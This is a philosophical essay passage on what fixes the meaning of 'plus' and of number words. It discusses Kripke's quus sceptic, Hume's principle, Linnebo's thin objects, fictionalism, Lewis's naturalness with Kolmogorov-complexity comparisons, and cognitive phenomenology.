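The number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if one can pair the Fs with the Gs, one to one, with nothing left over.

A waiter can see that a table has as many knives as forks without counting either. The neo-Fregean argument goes roughly as follows:

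1. People may adopt Hume's principle as an explanation of the phrase "the number of".
2. The knives pair off with the forks, so "the number of knives is the number of forks" is true.
3. "The number of knives" works as a name in this sentence.
4. An identity statement of this kind can be true only if the names in it refer to something.
5. So "the number of knives" refers to an object, which is a number.

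This explanation gives numbers no causal role, so if it succeeds, it meets Warren and Waxman's metaphysical constraint. Sider, in *Linnebo on thin existence*, quotes Hale and Wright's claim that the identity's truth requires only the pairing: "There is no gap for metaphysics to plug."

Hume's principle is also strong enough to prove Dedekind's axioms for arithmetic when added to second-order logic, as Hale and Wright (2001) explain in *To Bury Caesar*. The hardest part of the proof is showing that there are infinitely many numbers. Let 0 be the number of things that are not identical with themselves, of which there are none. Let 1 be the number of things identical with 0, and 2 the number of things identical with 0 or 1. In general, there are n + 1 numbers from 0 to n, so there is always a next number. The proof works because numbers are themselves objects that we can count.

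The principle helps against quus. If nothing is both an F and a G, the number of Fs plus the number of Gs is the number of things that are either. A heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57 together pair off with 125 chairs and not with 5, so "plus" cannot mean quus. The sceptic has to reinterpret "pair one to one". That is harder than reinterpreting "count", because a person pairs one marble with one chair at a time and does the same thing at each step, however many steps came before. As with adding in columns, the theorist still has to treat the point where she stops as an interruption of the procedure.

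Hume's principle does not rule out nonstandard numbers. It gives infinite collections a number too, so Frege needed to define the *natural* numbers as those that have every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. This definition builds in second-order induction, which excludes extra elements only if "every property" has its full meaning. The same problem affects Hume's principle itself, which says that two collections have the same number exactly when their members can be paired one to one. This means that some relation pairs them, and a Henkin model may lack that relation. So neo-Fregeans presuppose the full reading of second-order quantifiers that would fix the structure of the natural numbers.

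### Is Julius Caesar a number?

Frege noticed that his explanation was incomplete. Hume's principle applies when both sides of an identity have the form "the number of such-and-such", but it does not settle whether 3 is Julius Caesar. Similarly, defining directions by saying that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel does not settle whether England is the direction of the Earth's axis. Nobody would confuse the two, but Frege remarked that this "is no thanks to our definition of direction."

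Frege therefore defined numbers as extensions of concepts, which are roughly sets, but his axiom for extensions led to a contradiction. Hale and Wright point out that a consistent axiom of this kind would not have solved the problem either. It would state when two extensions are the same without settling whether Caesar is an extension.

No mathematician needs to know whether Caesar is a number, and Benacerraf rejects the question. In his view, an identity question makes sense only within a category. We can ask whether this lamppost is the one we saw yesterday because we know what makes lampposts the same, but we have no such criterion for a lamppost and a number. Hale and Wright give two reasons for taking the question seriously. First, if numerals name objects, there must be a fact about which objects they name. Second, a person who understands both "the number of forks" and "Caesar" should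 understand the sentence "The number of forks is Caesar". If Hume's principle gives that sentence no meaning, perhaps it never properly explained "the number of forks".

Their solution is that each basic kind of object has its own criterion of identity. Pairing determines whether numbers are the same, while perhaps psychological continuity determines whether people are. A *category* is the widest kind whose members share a criterion. Caesar and 3 then belong to different categories, and are different objects if nothing can belong to two categories at once. Hale and Wright ask whether one can prove this last claim, and answer, "Not conclusively, we think". Still, the solution fits how people normally think about Caesar. On its stricter version, Ernie and Johnny would also both be wrong, because sets are the same when they have the same members, and numbers have a different criterion.

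But the solution does not distinguish one number from another. Suppose "the number of" assigns 3 to every collection of two things and 2 to every collection of three, and otherwise works as usual. Hume's principle remains true, because two collections still receive the same object exactly when their members can be paired one to one. If we reinterpret the other arithmetical words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value, as it did when g and g + 1 changed places. This is awkward for neo-Fregeans, who hold that each numeral names a particular object.

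### Thin objects

Øystein Linnebo develops a related view in *Thin Objects* (2018). An object is *thin* if its existence makes no substantial demand on the world. Rayo explains in *The ultra-thin conception of objecthood* (2025) that Linnebo starts from Frege's idea that an object is whatever a possible singular term, such as a name, refers to. Much of Linnebo's argument is therefore about how little it takes to refer to an object.

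Sider describes Linnebo's example of a robot that detects parcels of matter, perhaps by touching one corner of a table and seeing another. The robot treats two parcels as parts of the same body when they are suitably related, for example by being joined together. Linnebo holds that this is enough for the robot to refer to the table, and that nobody has a more direct way of referring to bodies. Similarly, someone who begins with lines and treats parallel lines as giving the same direction can refer to directions. If reference to numbers works the same way, it would be no more mysterious than reference to tables.

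The robot's detecting and sorting are natural facts, but they may not determine what it refers to. *Linnebo on reference by abstraction* (2023) argues that Linnebo's theory cannot rule out a kind of indeterminacy in which a term's use and a criterion of identity together fail to determine which particular object the term refers to, and that without an argument against this indeterminacy, it is unclear how number words could be genuine singular terms. Burian (2024), in *Øystein Linnebo's "Thin" objects*, denies that Linnebo's conditions single out a referent, and warns that adding Lewis's naturalness to them would threaten the thinness of the objects. These critics make much the same complaint about Linnebo that he makes about even less demanding views in *Unbearable Lightness of Being*, a chapter of his book, where he criticises them for leaving it inexplicable why a term refers to one object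 and not another.

Linnebo can answer that reality is not divided into objects before people apply their concepts, so there are no rival candidates to choose between. He thinks this also removes the risk that the objects do not exist. Sider objects that Linnebo does not explain what about the world removes this risk, and that the theory itself might be false. Linnebo's answer also makes the objects depend on the concepts people apply, so one would have to know the content of the concept *number* before finding out whether those objects include nonstandard numbers.

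### "Seven" refers to seven

Perhaps reference needs no such explanation. On a *disquotational* theory, the pattern "'a' refers to a" captures everything about reference. For example, "seven" refers to seven, which nobody would deny. In *A Deflationary Theory of Reference*, Båve attributes versions of this theory to Field, Stephen Leeds and Paul Horwich.

Båve objects that what a word refers to depends on how people use it. If English speakers had used "seven" for eight, "seven" would have referred to eight. But the simple pattern makes "'seven' refers to seven" true by the meaning of "refers" alone. The pattern also applies only to words in one's own language. To cover the German word "sieben", Horwich adds the principle that a word and its correct translation refer to the same thing.

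Something must then make a translation correct. Suppose a stranger gives the same answers as you to every sum either of you will ever do. You could translate her "plus" as your "plus", or as your "quus" with the boundary set high enough. Your language contains both words, and the pattern gives each a referent, so it cannot help you choose. Kripke's sceptic asks this question about your own past use of "plus". It also arises for the four-bit adder, since we can translate its output 1000 as "8" or as "7". Horwich (1998) accepts in *Truth* that his approach to truth requires a separate theory of meaning, on which meaning depends on use. That theory must again explain how a finite amount of use can select addition.

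A similar pattern for truth seems to settle every arithmetical sentence. "Seven is prime" is true if and only if seven is prime. For any sentence R that the axioms neither prove nor refute, logic gives "R or not R", so either "R" or "not R" is true. An example in McGee's *Two Conceptions of Truth?* (2005) suggests that this is too easy. If Clare is a borderline case of being poor, the same reasoning implies that either "Clare is poor" or "Clare is not poor" is true, although nobody supposes that people's use of "poor" fixes a limit to the penny. McGee therefore recognises a second conception of truth, on which people's practices and the facts must together make a sentence true. He thinks that those practices select a family of acceptable interpretations, not just one. Determinate truth in Warren and Waxman's sense is truth of this second kind. A disquotationalist may reject that notion, but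 must then describe the difference between "Clare is poor" and "seven is prime" in another way.

### Agreement within a community

Kripke's own response to the sceptic, which he called a *sceptical solution*, replaces the missing fact with conditions in which people are entitled to say that someone means addition. A teacher may say it of a pupil whose answers agree with the teacher's often enough and whose mistakes are of a familiar kind. Others go on saying it unless the pupil starts giving answers like 5 for 68 + 57. Saying so is useful because a customer who believes that a grocer means addition will expect the grocer's total to match his own. If we consider a person on her own, nobody else's answers can count against hers, so whatever seems right to her is right.

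We naturally say that if Jones means addition, he will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. This sounds like a claim about something in Jones that produces the answer. Kripke thinks it commits us only to taking back "Jones means addition" if Jones persistently answers differently. He does not claim that the right answer is whatever the community gives. That would be a dispositional theory about a group, and a group, like a person, can make mistakes and can only add numbers up to some size.

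A distant community might behave exactly as ours does for as long as it exists. The sceptic suggests that its members mean a quus-like function that differs from addition only for numbers beyond their reach. On Kripke's view, no hidden fact could make this true, and since their answers agree with ours, we are entitled to say that they mean addition. The sceptic's suggestion therefore plays no role in anyone's practice, and to that extent the problem disappears.

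The same problem arises for the sentence "They mean addition". If there is no fact about what anyone means, there is apparently no fact about what this sentence means either. Boghossian argued that Kripke's conclusion spreads in this way from sentences about meaning to all sentences. Kripke allowed people to call "Jones means addition" true, since in his view this merely repeats that Jones means addition. This disquotational view of truth again does not explain what gives the words their content.

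### Arithmetic as fiction

*A Nominalist Alternative to Reference by Abstraction* (Pearce 2022) offers a way to resist Linnebo by denying that certain abstraction principles, such as Hume's principle, are enough for reference. (A nominalist holds that there are no abstract objects.) On this view, the waiter can pair the knives with the forks and still refer to nothing by "the number of forks". Fictionalists add that arithmetic is a useful story. Field, who developed this position in *Science Without Numbers* (1980), compares "2 + 2 = 4" with "Oliver Twist lived in London". He holds that each is true according to a well-known story, but not literally true. For fictionalists, "seven" names nothing, so there is no question of whether it names Caesar or a set.

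Fictionalists still have to explain what makes 125, and not 5, the answer according to the story. They can appeal to sentences that use numerals without naming numbers. Benacerraf notes that logicians can express "there are seventeen lions in the zoo" by saying that there is a lion, and another, and so on up to seventeen, and no more. It follows from logic alone that if a zoo has exactly 68 lions and exactly 57 tigers, and no lion is a tiger, then it has exactly 125 animals of these two kinds. The proof is extremely long, but arithmetic provides a shortcut.

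Field required the story to be *conservative*, as Belnap required of new logical words. Adding it to claims about lions and tigers must not yield any conclusion about them that did not already follow. A story with quus instead of addition fails this test, since it would let us infer that the zoo has only five of these animals. It still fails if quus departs from addition only at higher numbers, because the test applies to claims about collections of every size, whether or not such collections exist. This gives us a good reason to prefer addition, and the reason does not depend on numbers or on anyone's contact with them. The sceptic's best reply is to question what "every size" covers.

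Fictionalists can also accept that the story of arithmetic may leave some sentences undecided, just as Dickens does not specify Oliver's blood group. But they need to say what the story includes besides its axioms. Usually they say it includes whatever follows from the axioms, where a sentence follows if it has a proof with finitely many steps. On a nonstandard interpretation of "finitely many", something with more steps than any ordinary number could count as a proof, and the story might then include 0 = 1. Field avoids this by treating logical consequence as basic instead of defining it in terms of proofs. A naturalist would then have to explain what fixes the meaning of "follows from".

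## Naturalness and simplicity of functions

Several of the proposals discussed so far rely on a preference for simple rules. Millikan needs it to exclude the quoverfly rule, and Murzi and Topey would need it to exclude a reading of "everything" whose range grows with the speaker's vocabulary. David Lewis made such a preference part of what fixes meaning.

Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) starts from the idea that some properties mark real similarities better than others. Green things resemble one another, but grue things need not. Something is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Lewis calls green the more *natural* property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists addition and quus as another such pair, with addition as the more natural. On this view, the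 difference does not depend on human interests and would exist even if there had never been intelligent life.

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) applies the ranking to reference. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances fitting what people say and accept with assigning natural things to their words. People can still refer to something unnatural if their use singles it out, as Lewis does with an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. But if "plus" could mean either addition or a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers nobody will reach, both fit people's use equally well, so "plus" means addition because addition is more natural.

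Putnam would call this just more theory, since one can reinterpret "natural" along with every other word. Lewis answers that the words' referents must *be* natural, and that it is not enough for the sentence "our words have natural referents" to be true on some interpretation. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees with Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride about whether Lewis meant naturalness to govern words directly or only through thoughts.

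### Kripke on simplicity

Kripke anticipated the reply that "you meant plus" is a simpler, and therefore better, hypothesis than "you meant quus", but he thought it misunderstood the sceptic's problem. If two physicists explain the same data by different hypotheses about electrons, simplicity may be a reason to believe one of them. But facts about the electrons make one hypothesis right, and an omniscient being who could see those facts would not need simplicity. The sceptic claims that even an omniscient being would find no fact that makes "you meant plus" true. If so, simplicity cannot make it probable either.

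Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because it treats naturalness as partly determining that you meant addition, not as evidence for some further fact. Similarly, if two chess players finish a tournament with equal points and the rules give the title to whoever won their game against each other, the result of that game makes one of them the winner rather than being evidence of who won. An omniscient being could therefore work out what you meant by looking at how you use "plus", finding the functions that fit that use, and checking which of them is the most natural.

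According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011), Lewis had held since 1975 that words mean whatever the best theory of a population's sentences assigns to them. Williams reads naturalness as Lewis's way of making "best" objective, because it measures how simple such a theory is. On this reading, linguists are right to prefer simple theories of what words mean because simplicity is part of what makes such a theory true.

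The proposal does less to meet Kripke's requirement that the facts show why you are justified in answering 125, since you did not consult a ranking of functions before you answered. Lewis would say that this does not matter to reference, because in his view people's thoughts do not settle how their words get their referents. That reply is reasonable if the only question is what "plus" means, but it does not explain why your answer is justified.

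### Measuring definitions

The proposal works only if addition is more natural than its rivals in some sense that can be explained. Lewis's measure starts with the *perfectly natural* properties, which he expected physics to discover, such as mass, charge and the properties of quarks. Other properties are more natural the shorter their shortest definitions in terms of these. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then having both takes one "and" to define. Cats and pencils need very long definitions, and gerrymandered things need even longer ones.

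Sider raised the worry that green and grue might both have only infinite definitions in physical terms, in which case they would be equally natural. Addition and quus do not have this problem. Using 0 and successor, one can define "x + y = z" as follows. It holds if and only if x, y and z stand in every relation R that meets two conditions:

- for every number a, R holds between a, 0 and a;
- whenever R holds between a, b and c, it also holds between a, S(b) and S(c).

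One can then define "x quus y = z" as "either x and y are both less than 57 and x + y = z, or they are not both less than 57 and z = 5". This definition includes the definition of addition and also uses "less than", 57 and 5, so it is the longer of the two.

But these definitions use "0", "successor", "every relation" and the ordinary logical words, none of which come from physics. If "successor" stood for the next item in a series that swaps 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ + 1, the same short definition would give an altered addition, and ordinary addition would need an extra clause. Lewis's measure therefore favours ordinary addition only if the ordinary successor relation is already more natural than the altered one.

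There are two ways to support that assumption. One is to define numbers in logical terms, as neo-Fregeans do, so that adding corresponds to combining collections with no members in common. Then only logical words have to be natural. The other is to look for something like addition in physics. The philosopher M. Eddon argued in 2013 that the best account of quantities such as mass needs perfectly natural relations among the properties themselves, such as the relation between the masses 2 kg, 3 kg and 5 kg, where the third is the sum of the first two. If Eddon is right, the physical world contains a natural relation with the form of addition, and apparently none with the form of quus. This is probably the most promising route for a naturalist, who would still have to connect people's word "plus", which they mostly learn from counting, with relations among masses.

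### Measuring programs

Another measure of a function's simplicity is its *Kolmogorov complexity* (K), the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) mentions it in a footnote as a possible refinement of Lewis's measure.

The programming language Python gives a rough idea of how much longer a description quus needs than addition. Addition is `x+y`, which has 3 characters. A version of quus with its boundary at 10¹⁰⁰ is `x+y if max(x,y)<10**100 else 5`, which has 30. At eight bits per character, the difference is 216 bits. Moving the boundary from 57 to 10¹⁰⁰ accounts for only five of the 27 extra characters. Replacing `10**100` with `9**9**9` adds no characters, and the boundary then has more than 369 million digits.

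In general, for a quus with its boundary at N,

K(quus) ≤ K(plus) + K(N) + c,

where c is a fixed cost for comparing the inputs with N and putting the parts together. Most very large numbers have no short description, so most functions with distant boundaries need enormous programs. But the sceptic can choose a boundary that is easy to describe. Addition is then simpler than its best rivals, but only by a small margin, and the margin does not grow as the boundary moves out of reach.

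A small advantage in naturalness is enough to decide between functions that fit a person's dispositions equally well. However, Lewis also weighs naturalness against fit, and one rival arguably fits her dispositions better than addition does. This function equals the sum wherever she would give an answer and has no value where she would give up. A simple approximation to it would take only a few hundred more bits to specify than addition. Lewis described the terms of the trade-off as vague. To select addition, he needs either to give those extra bits a lot of weight or, like Warren, to have a reason not to count her giving up as part of her use of "plus".

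The measure also depends on the programming language. Mathematicians have proved an *invariance theorem* that limits this dependence. Suppose that A and B are languages in which one can write a program for anything computable. Then there is a number c such that, for every computable function f,

|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c.

This is because an interpreter written in A can run programs written in B. Adding the interpreter to the shortest B program for f gives an A program for f that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on f.

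This is useful for comparing functions whose complexities differ greatly. But an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, while the complexities of addition and a well-chosen quus differ by a few hundred, so the theorem allows two languages to rank them in opposite orders. Many computer processors have a single instruction that adds numbers of up to 64 bits. If the total is too large, the result starts again from 0, so a program needs several steps to add longer numbers correctly. People can add larger numbers with pencil and paper, so their use of "plus" rules this function out. But a hypothetical processor could handle numbers of a trillion bits in one instruction, and writing out such a number at one digit per second would take someone more than nine thousand years. In this processor's language, a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for people to add has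 a one-line program, and addition needs a longer one.

A theorist therefore has to say which language to use when measuring simplicity. Lewis would choose a language with terms for the perfectly natural properties. Another option is the language of the human brain, if it has one, which Piantadosi and colleagues use when they model how children learn to count. Williams considers using an ordinary human language but finds this problematic. If the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than "green", a measure based on English would wrongly favour the meaning of "green" as the meaning of "vert". A measure based on the brain is less arbitrary, and psychologists could study it. But it would make addition simple for humans, whereas Lewis wanted addition to be simple regardless of who is adding.

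### Natural meanings for logical words

Definitions and programs both take some logical operations for granted. According to Williams, Lewis's measure seems to need "and", "not", an unrestricted "all", identity and perhaps a few others. These would all count as maximally natural, although they are not among the properties physics discovers. The list also has to be short, because if any truth function could be basic, a theorist could shorten a complicated definition by replacing its many connectives with a single new one.

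Sider accepts the consequence and extends naturalness to logic, holding that reality has logical as well as physical structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that at least one of "and" and "or" stands for part of this structure, as does at least one of "some" and "all", but that "necessarily" does not. He argues, much as Kripke's sceptic would, that something must make "everything" mean everything, and not something that behaves the same way in the sentences people have used so far but strangely in new ones. Sider thinks it is the same thing that excludes grue. This would favour "and" over "quand", which changes its meaning in very long sentences, and an unrestricted "everything" over one whose range depends on the speaker's vocabulary.

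One could try to resist Sider by extending people's dispositions to sentences they will never use. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, shows that even this would not be enough:

1. Some claims are impossible to express in our language. A language with no word for knowledge could not express the claim that a certain philosopher knows that grass is green, and some richer language probably stands to ours as ours stands to that one.
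2. Take such a claim, and consider a condition that everything meets if the claim is true and nothing meets if it is false. No predicate of ours expresses this condition.
3. Let "something" have its usual meaning, except that "something meets this condition" means that monkeys fly.

Since we cannot formulate the condition, the deviant "something" agrees with the ordinary one on every sentence of our language, so no facts about the use of sentences could exclude it. Naturalness could exclude it, but only if the meanings of logical words can be more or less natural.

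An inferentialist might not object, because if the meaning of "something" is just its role in inference, both versions have the same meaning. Sud considers it ad hoc to say this only about logical words, and another of his results does not depend on it. He reinterprets a predicate that could not apply to anything, such as "not identical with itself", to stand for a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have. He then adjusts "something", "or" and "not" so that every sentence keeps its meaning. The deviant interpretation of the predicate is at least as natural as the ordinary one, so someone who relies on naturalness to fix the meanings of predicates needs it for logical words too.

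Both results leave the sums and laws of arithmetic unchanged, since all sentences keep their truth conditions. But they show that naturalness cannot do what Lewis wanted if only physical properties can be natural. Sud takes this as a reason for naturalists about predicates to accept natural logical meanings. A philosopher who finds such meanings incredible could instead conclude that naturalness was the wrong solution.

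### When talk about people is really about numbers

Williams grants that addition is more natural than quus, and that naturalness excludes interpretations that merely swap things around. If the ordinary interpretation takes n symbols to write down, one that swaps London and Sydney apparently takes at least n + 1, because it adds the swap to the ordinary interpretation. But there might be a shorter way to describe the result. In at least one mathematical case, a swap doesn't seem to make the interpretation less natural. The complex numbers contain two square roots of −1, called i and −i. If one exchanges them throughout, all sums and products still match, and neither root seems more natural than the other. Williams thinks we might be happy with indeterminacy in such a remote case.

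He is more worried about interpretations built from scratch. His argument runs:

1. Collect everything a community finds too obvious to question, and suppose that none of it requires infinitely many things to exist.
2. Leon Henkin showed how to construct an interpretation that makes any consistent theory true, and one can build it out of numbers. If the whole theory were "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog", one could let "dog" apply to 0 and not to 1.
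3. Since only finitely many numbers are involved, one can specify the interpretation by a long list. Say that the list contains m connectives.
4. The ordinary interpretation assigns people, tables and stones to words, and the definitions of these in terms of fundamental physics are also very long.
5. Imagine worlds that are just like ours down to the quarks, but in which quarks consist of smaller particles, those of still smaller ones, and so on. Each new layer makes the ordinary definitions longer, while m stays the same.
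6. In some of these worlds, the interpretation in terms of numbers is the shorter one. By Lewis's measure, people there refer to numbers when they use each other's names.

Williams calls such worlds *Pythagorean*. He finds it unbelievable that people's words could refer to numbers because of what lies beneath the quarks. He adds that we have no reason to be confident that our own world isn't Pythagorean, since nobody knows which of the two definitions is longer.

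Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that the comparison in step 6 makes no sense. If a definition in mathematical terms has 2,000 connectives and one in physical terms has 2,500, that does not make the first simpler, just as one cannot directly compare the numbers for two high jumps if one is measured in centimetres and the other in inches. He proposes that all candidates must be defined in the same fundamental terms.

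Addition and quus meet this condition, so one can still compare them. But Drobňák also holds that an interpretation with no definitional link to anything fundamental has no degree of naturalness. If only physical properties are fundamental, then addition may have none either, like Williams's interpretation. Someone could avoid this by accepting Eddon's relations among quantities, or by adding mathematical notions to the fundamental ones. The second option requires a way to weigh mathematical definitions against physical ones, which Drobňák doubts anyone can supply.

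Williams mentions that one could instead deny that perfectly natural properties exist only at the level of fundamental physics. If being human were highly natural in itself, extra layers below the quarks would make no difference. This response weakens the link with physics that made Lewis's ranking attractive to physicalists, but it seems easier to accept than letting names refer to numbers.

### Which numbers and which sets

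Most people believe that there are infinitely many numbers, so Williams's finite list would not work for their arithmetic, but another version does. If what people accept is consistent and includes the usual axioms, logicians can define an interpretation like Henkin's with a single formula of arithmetic. Truth on that interpretation is also definable in arithmetic, whereas Alfred Tarski proved that truth about the standard numbers is not. Some sentence must therefore be true on this interpretation and false of the standard numbers, or the reverse, so the interpretation's numbers are nonstandard.

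Naturalness fairly clearly favors the ordinary numbers over these nonstandard ones. The formula that defines the nonstandard numbers is itself about ordinary numbers, so their full definition has to include that of the ordinary numbers and add to it. The result is even clearer if we measure simplicity by program length. The shortest program for quus is a few hundred bits longer than the one for addition. But by Tennenbaum's theorem, no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model, so nonstandard addition has no shortest program to compare.

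Sceptics will again reinterpret "program". Lewis can answer them as he answered Putnam, but only by assuming that there is an objective difference between finite and infinite that words can refer to. If there is, naturalness can explain how people come to mean the standard numbers, but this explanation would not persuade someone who doubts that the difference exists.

Naturalness gives a much less convincing answer to the question of which objects the numbers are. Of Benacerraf's two boys, Johnny has the shorter rule for getting from n to the next number, since Ernie's set also has to include the members of n. But Ernie can define "less than" as "is a member of", while Johnny needs a more complicated definition. Which account is simpler may therefore depend on which words the comparison includes. In any case, a shorter definition would be an odd reason to conclude that 17 has exactly one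 member. Lewis did not use naturalness in this way for sets. As Schwarz explains, Lewis held in 1993 that no particular thing is privileged as the set whose only member is Phobos. On this view, talk about sets is general talk about all the relations that meet certain formal conditions.

Naturalness also does not clearly select one universe of sets. The standard numbers seem natural partly because they contain nothing unnecessary. If the same were true of sets, the best candidate would be Gödel's *constructible* universe, in which each stage adds only the sets definable from those already there. The continuum hypothesis is true in this universe, but most set theorists think that it leaves sets out, and that each stage should contain every possible collection of things from earlier stages. That idea is also short to state, and it does not determine whether the continuum hypothesis is true.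 Someone like Sider could insist that "every collection" has one perfectly natural meaning, which would make the hypothesis determinately true or determinately false. This position is coherent, but neither measure of length supports it, and it comes close to simply asserting that the hypothesis is determinate.

### Whether a naturalist can accept naturalness

Facts about naturalness are not about meaning, so a naturalistic theory of content may in principle appeal to them. Warren and Waxman's restriction on abstract objects is harder to satisfy. If "plus" means addition because of a feature of the function itself, an abstract object is helping to explain what people mean.

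Lewis's answer to Kripke suggests a way round this. Sud reports that Lewis took adding to be a more natural *activity* than quadding, and so a better candidate for what someone intends to do. One can compare activities without assuming that the functions have any influence. Adding in columns without a stopping point is plausibly the more natural activity, because it treats every column alike. If so, Lewis's answer gives the theory of dispositions a reason it lacked for regarding giving up as an interruption. This does not help with sets, because people have no comparable activity that goes through all the collections of numbers.

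One can still ask why naturalness should affect meaning. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, points out that Lewis's theory makes the reference of the ancient Romans' words depend partly on fundamental physics, of which they knew nothing. He imagines a philosopher called Crazy Cate who accepts the structure of Lewis's theory but measures definitions in a language whose basic words stand for gerrymandered properties. Cate's theory gives absurd results, but Lewis's defenders should be able to say what else is wrong with it. They may reply that nothing else is needed, since a theory deserves belief if it gives the right referents and is otherwise good. Lewis's theory does well with some scientific terms. For example, Newton did not distinguish an object's rest mass from a quantity that also includes its energy of motion, but today's physicists take him to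 have meant rest mass, which is the more natural of the two.

For "plus", this kind of support is weak. Everyone already agrees that people mean addition, so the fact that a ranking puts addition first is little evidence for that ranking. The other uses of naturalness would provide stronger support. Scientists who have seen only green emeralds expect the next one to be green and not grue, and Lewis also used natural properties to explain what makes something a law of nature. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis argues that physicalists in particular should accept the ranking, because physicists claim to discover which properties are elite. This is a good argument for mass and charge, but it does not obviously extend to successor or "every", since physicists use these without having discovered them.

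Some philosophers reject the ranking. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes revising Lewis's accounts of reference and other subjects so that they don't need perfectly natural properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics think that people who call green more natural than grue are projecting their own concerns onto the world. If those critics are right, one can still say that "plus" means addition because humans find addition simplest. But then creatures who found quaddition simpler would mean quus by "plus", even if they gave all the same answers we do.

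## Conscious experience as the source of mathematical content

A person who thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 normally knows what she is thinking without having to rank functions by simplicity. Some philosophers take this as a clue to where content comes from. Pain and seeing red have a *phenomenal character*, meaning there is something it is like to be in these states. These philosophers hold that thinking has a phenomenal character too, and that this character makes a thought be about addition rather than quus.

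Horgan and Tienson give the example "Visiting relatives can be boring." One can hear this as a remark about relatives who visit, or about going to visit them. The sounds and mental images may be the same both times, but they say the experience is different. They conclude that thinking has an experiential character beyond that of sensation, imagery and emotion, which philosophers call *cognitive phenomenology*. Pautz points out that its existence would not show that it fixes content. It fixes content only if having a certain cognitive experience is enough, whatever else is true of a person, for her to be thinking a certain thing.

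The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three theses about phenomenal character and content. The weak thesis is that some mental states have their content because of their phenomenal character. The moderate thesis adds that all other contentful states get their content at least partly from these. The strong thesis is that all contentful states have their content because of their phenomenal character, which makes it hard to explain how someone who is fast asleep can still believe that seven is prime. David Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, defends a version on which the contents of thoughts are kinds of experience, as scarlet is a kind of red. He accepts that nobody has a naturalistic explanation of experience, and would rather set naturalism aside than deny what he thinks we know from our own experience.

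### The argument by elimination

Graham, Horgan and Tienson draw on Kripke's sceptic and on W. V. Quine. Quine argued in 1960 that whatever a speaker does when she sees a rabbit and says "rabbit" also fits an interpretation on which the word means "undetached part of a rabbit". In Pautz's reconstruction, their argument runs:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
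2. Quine and Kripke's sceptic are right that physical facts do not determine them.
3. If physical facts do not determine them, only cognitive phenomenology can.
4. So cognitive phenomenology determines what people believe and mean.

Someone could reject premise 1 for arithmetic while accepting it for beliefs closely connected with perception. Horgan and Graham reply that determinacy is simply obvious. But if the members of a community behaved as we do and had the same sensory experiences, but had no cognitive phenomenology, they would find the determinacy of their thoughts just as obvious. On Horgan and Graham's theory, they would be wrong, so this feeling of obviousness is weak evidence. A better reason to accept premise 1 for everyday sums is that otherwise "68 plus 57 is 125" would not be determinately true.

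Premise 2 would be more plausible if it were limited to the claim that history, dispositions and inferences do not rule out every deviant function unless the theorist also appeals to naturalness. Horgan and Graham object that this appeal would make it a brute fact that naturalness affects meaning. Pautz replies that everyone already believes that addition is more natural than quus. He adds that, for Lewis, referring to something just *is* standing in a relation to it that partly involves naturalness, and that identities need no explanation. This second reply is less convincing, because Crazy Cate could say the same about her gerrymandered ranking.

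Premise 3 leaves out at least two alternatives. One, which goes back to Franz Brentano, is that thinking about addition is a basic fact about a person and need not have any special feel. The other is that ordinary sensory experience, together with how people use words, is enough to fix mathematical content.

Strawson claims that no causal circumstances are needed for thinking about the number 2. He allows that they are needed, along with experience, for thinking about a particular river, since someone on a distant planet could have exactly the same experience while thinking about a different river. Numbers are very hard for tracking theories to explain because they are abstract, but their abstractness makes them the easiest case for Strawson. This is an advantage of his view if experience can fix content by itself, but he does not explain how it does so.

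To make the general claim plausible, Horgan and Tienson start with perception. They argue that anyone with exactly the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked seems to see a crooked picture, so the experience itself settles what would make it accurate. They think the same is true of consciously believing that a picture behind you is crooked. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that the point extends to beliefs. Two people can imagine the same plate of meatloaf while one thinks that dinner will be meatloaf and the other thinks that soy loaf would be healthier. Similarly, two people could picture the same written sum and mean different functions by "+".

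Horgan and Tienson can answer that the difference lies in non-sensory experience. Bailey and Richards then ask why, if this experience always varies with content, we should think that the experience explains the content and not the reverse. This question does not arise for Pitt, who identifies the experience with the content. But if the experience of thinking about addition is simply the thought about addition, the experience is not an independent fact that explains what the thought is about.

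### What Mary does not know

The philosopher Philip Goff argues that physical facts about the brain could never reveal such experiences. He adapts Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. In Goff's version, Mary studies the brain of a man who hears the word "plus" and understands it:

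1. Mary knows all the intrinsic physical facts about the man, which are the facts about what is going on inside him, leaving out his history and surroundings.
2. Consciousness is inside the head.
3. So if it is a physical fact that he experiences "plus" as meaning addition, Mary knows it.
4. She does not know it, because everything she knows fits quus equally well.
5. If she had access to his experience, she would learn that he experiences "plus" as meaning addition and not quus.
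6. So there is a fact about his experience that is not physical.

Steps 1 to 4 do not affect most naturalistic theories of content, because these theories do not try to find content inside the head. Millikan appeals to evolutionary history, for instance, and Lewis to how natural one function is compared with another. Goff argues that believers in cognitive phenomenology cannot easily borrow these answers if they also think consciousness depends only on the brain.

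The argument makes three assumptions that one can question and do without:

- *Consciousness is inside the head.* Some philosophers hold that seeing a tomato partly consists in being related to the tomato. One can allow for this by letting Mary know all the physical facts, including those about the man's history and surroundings.
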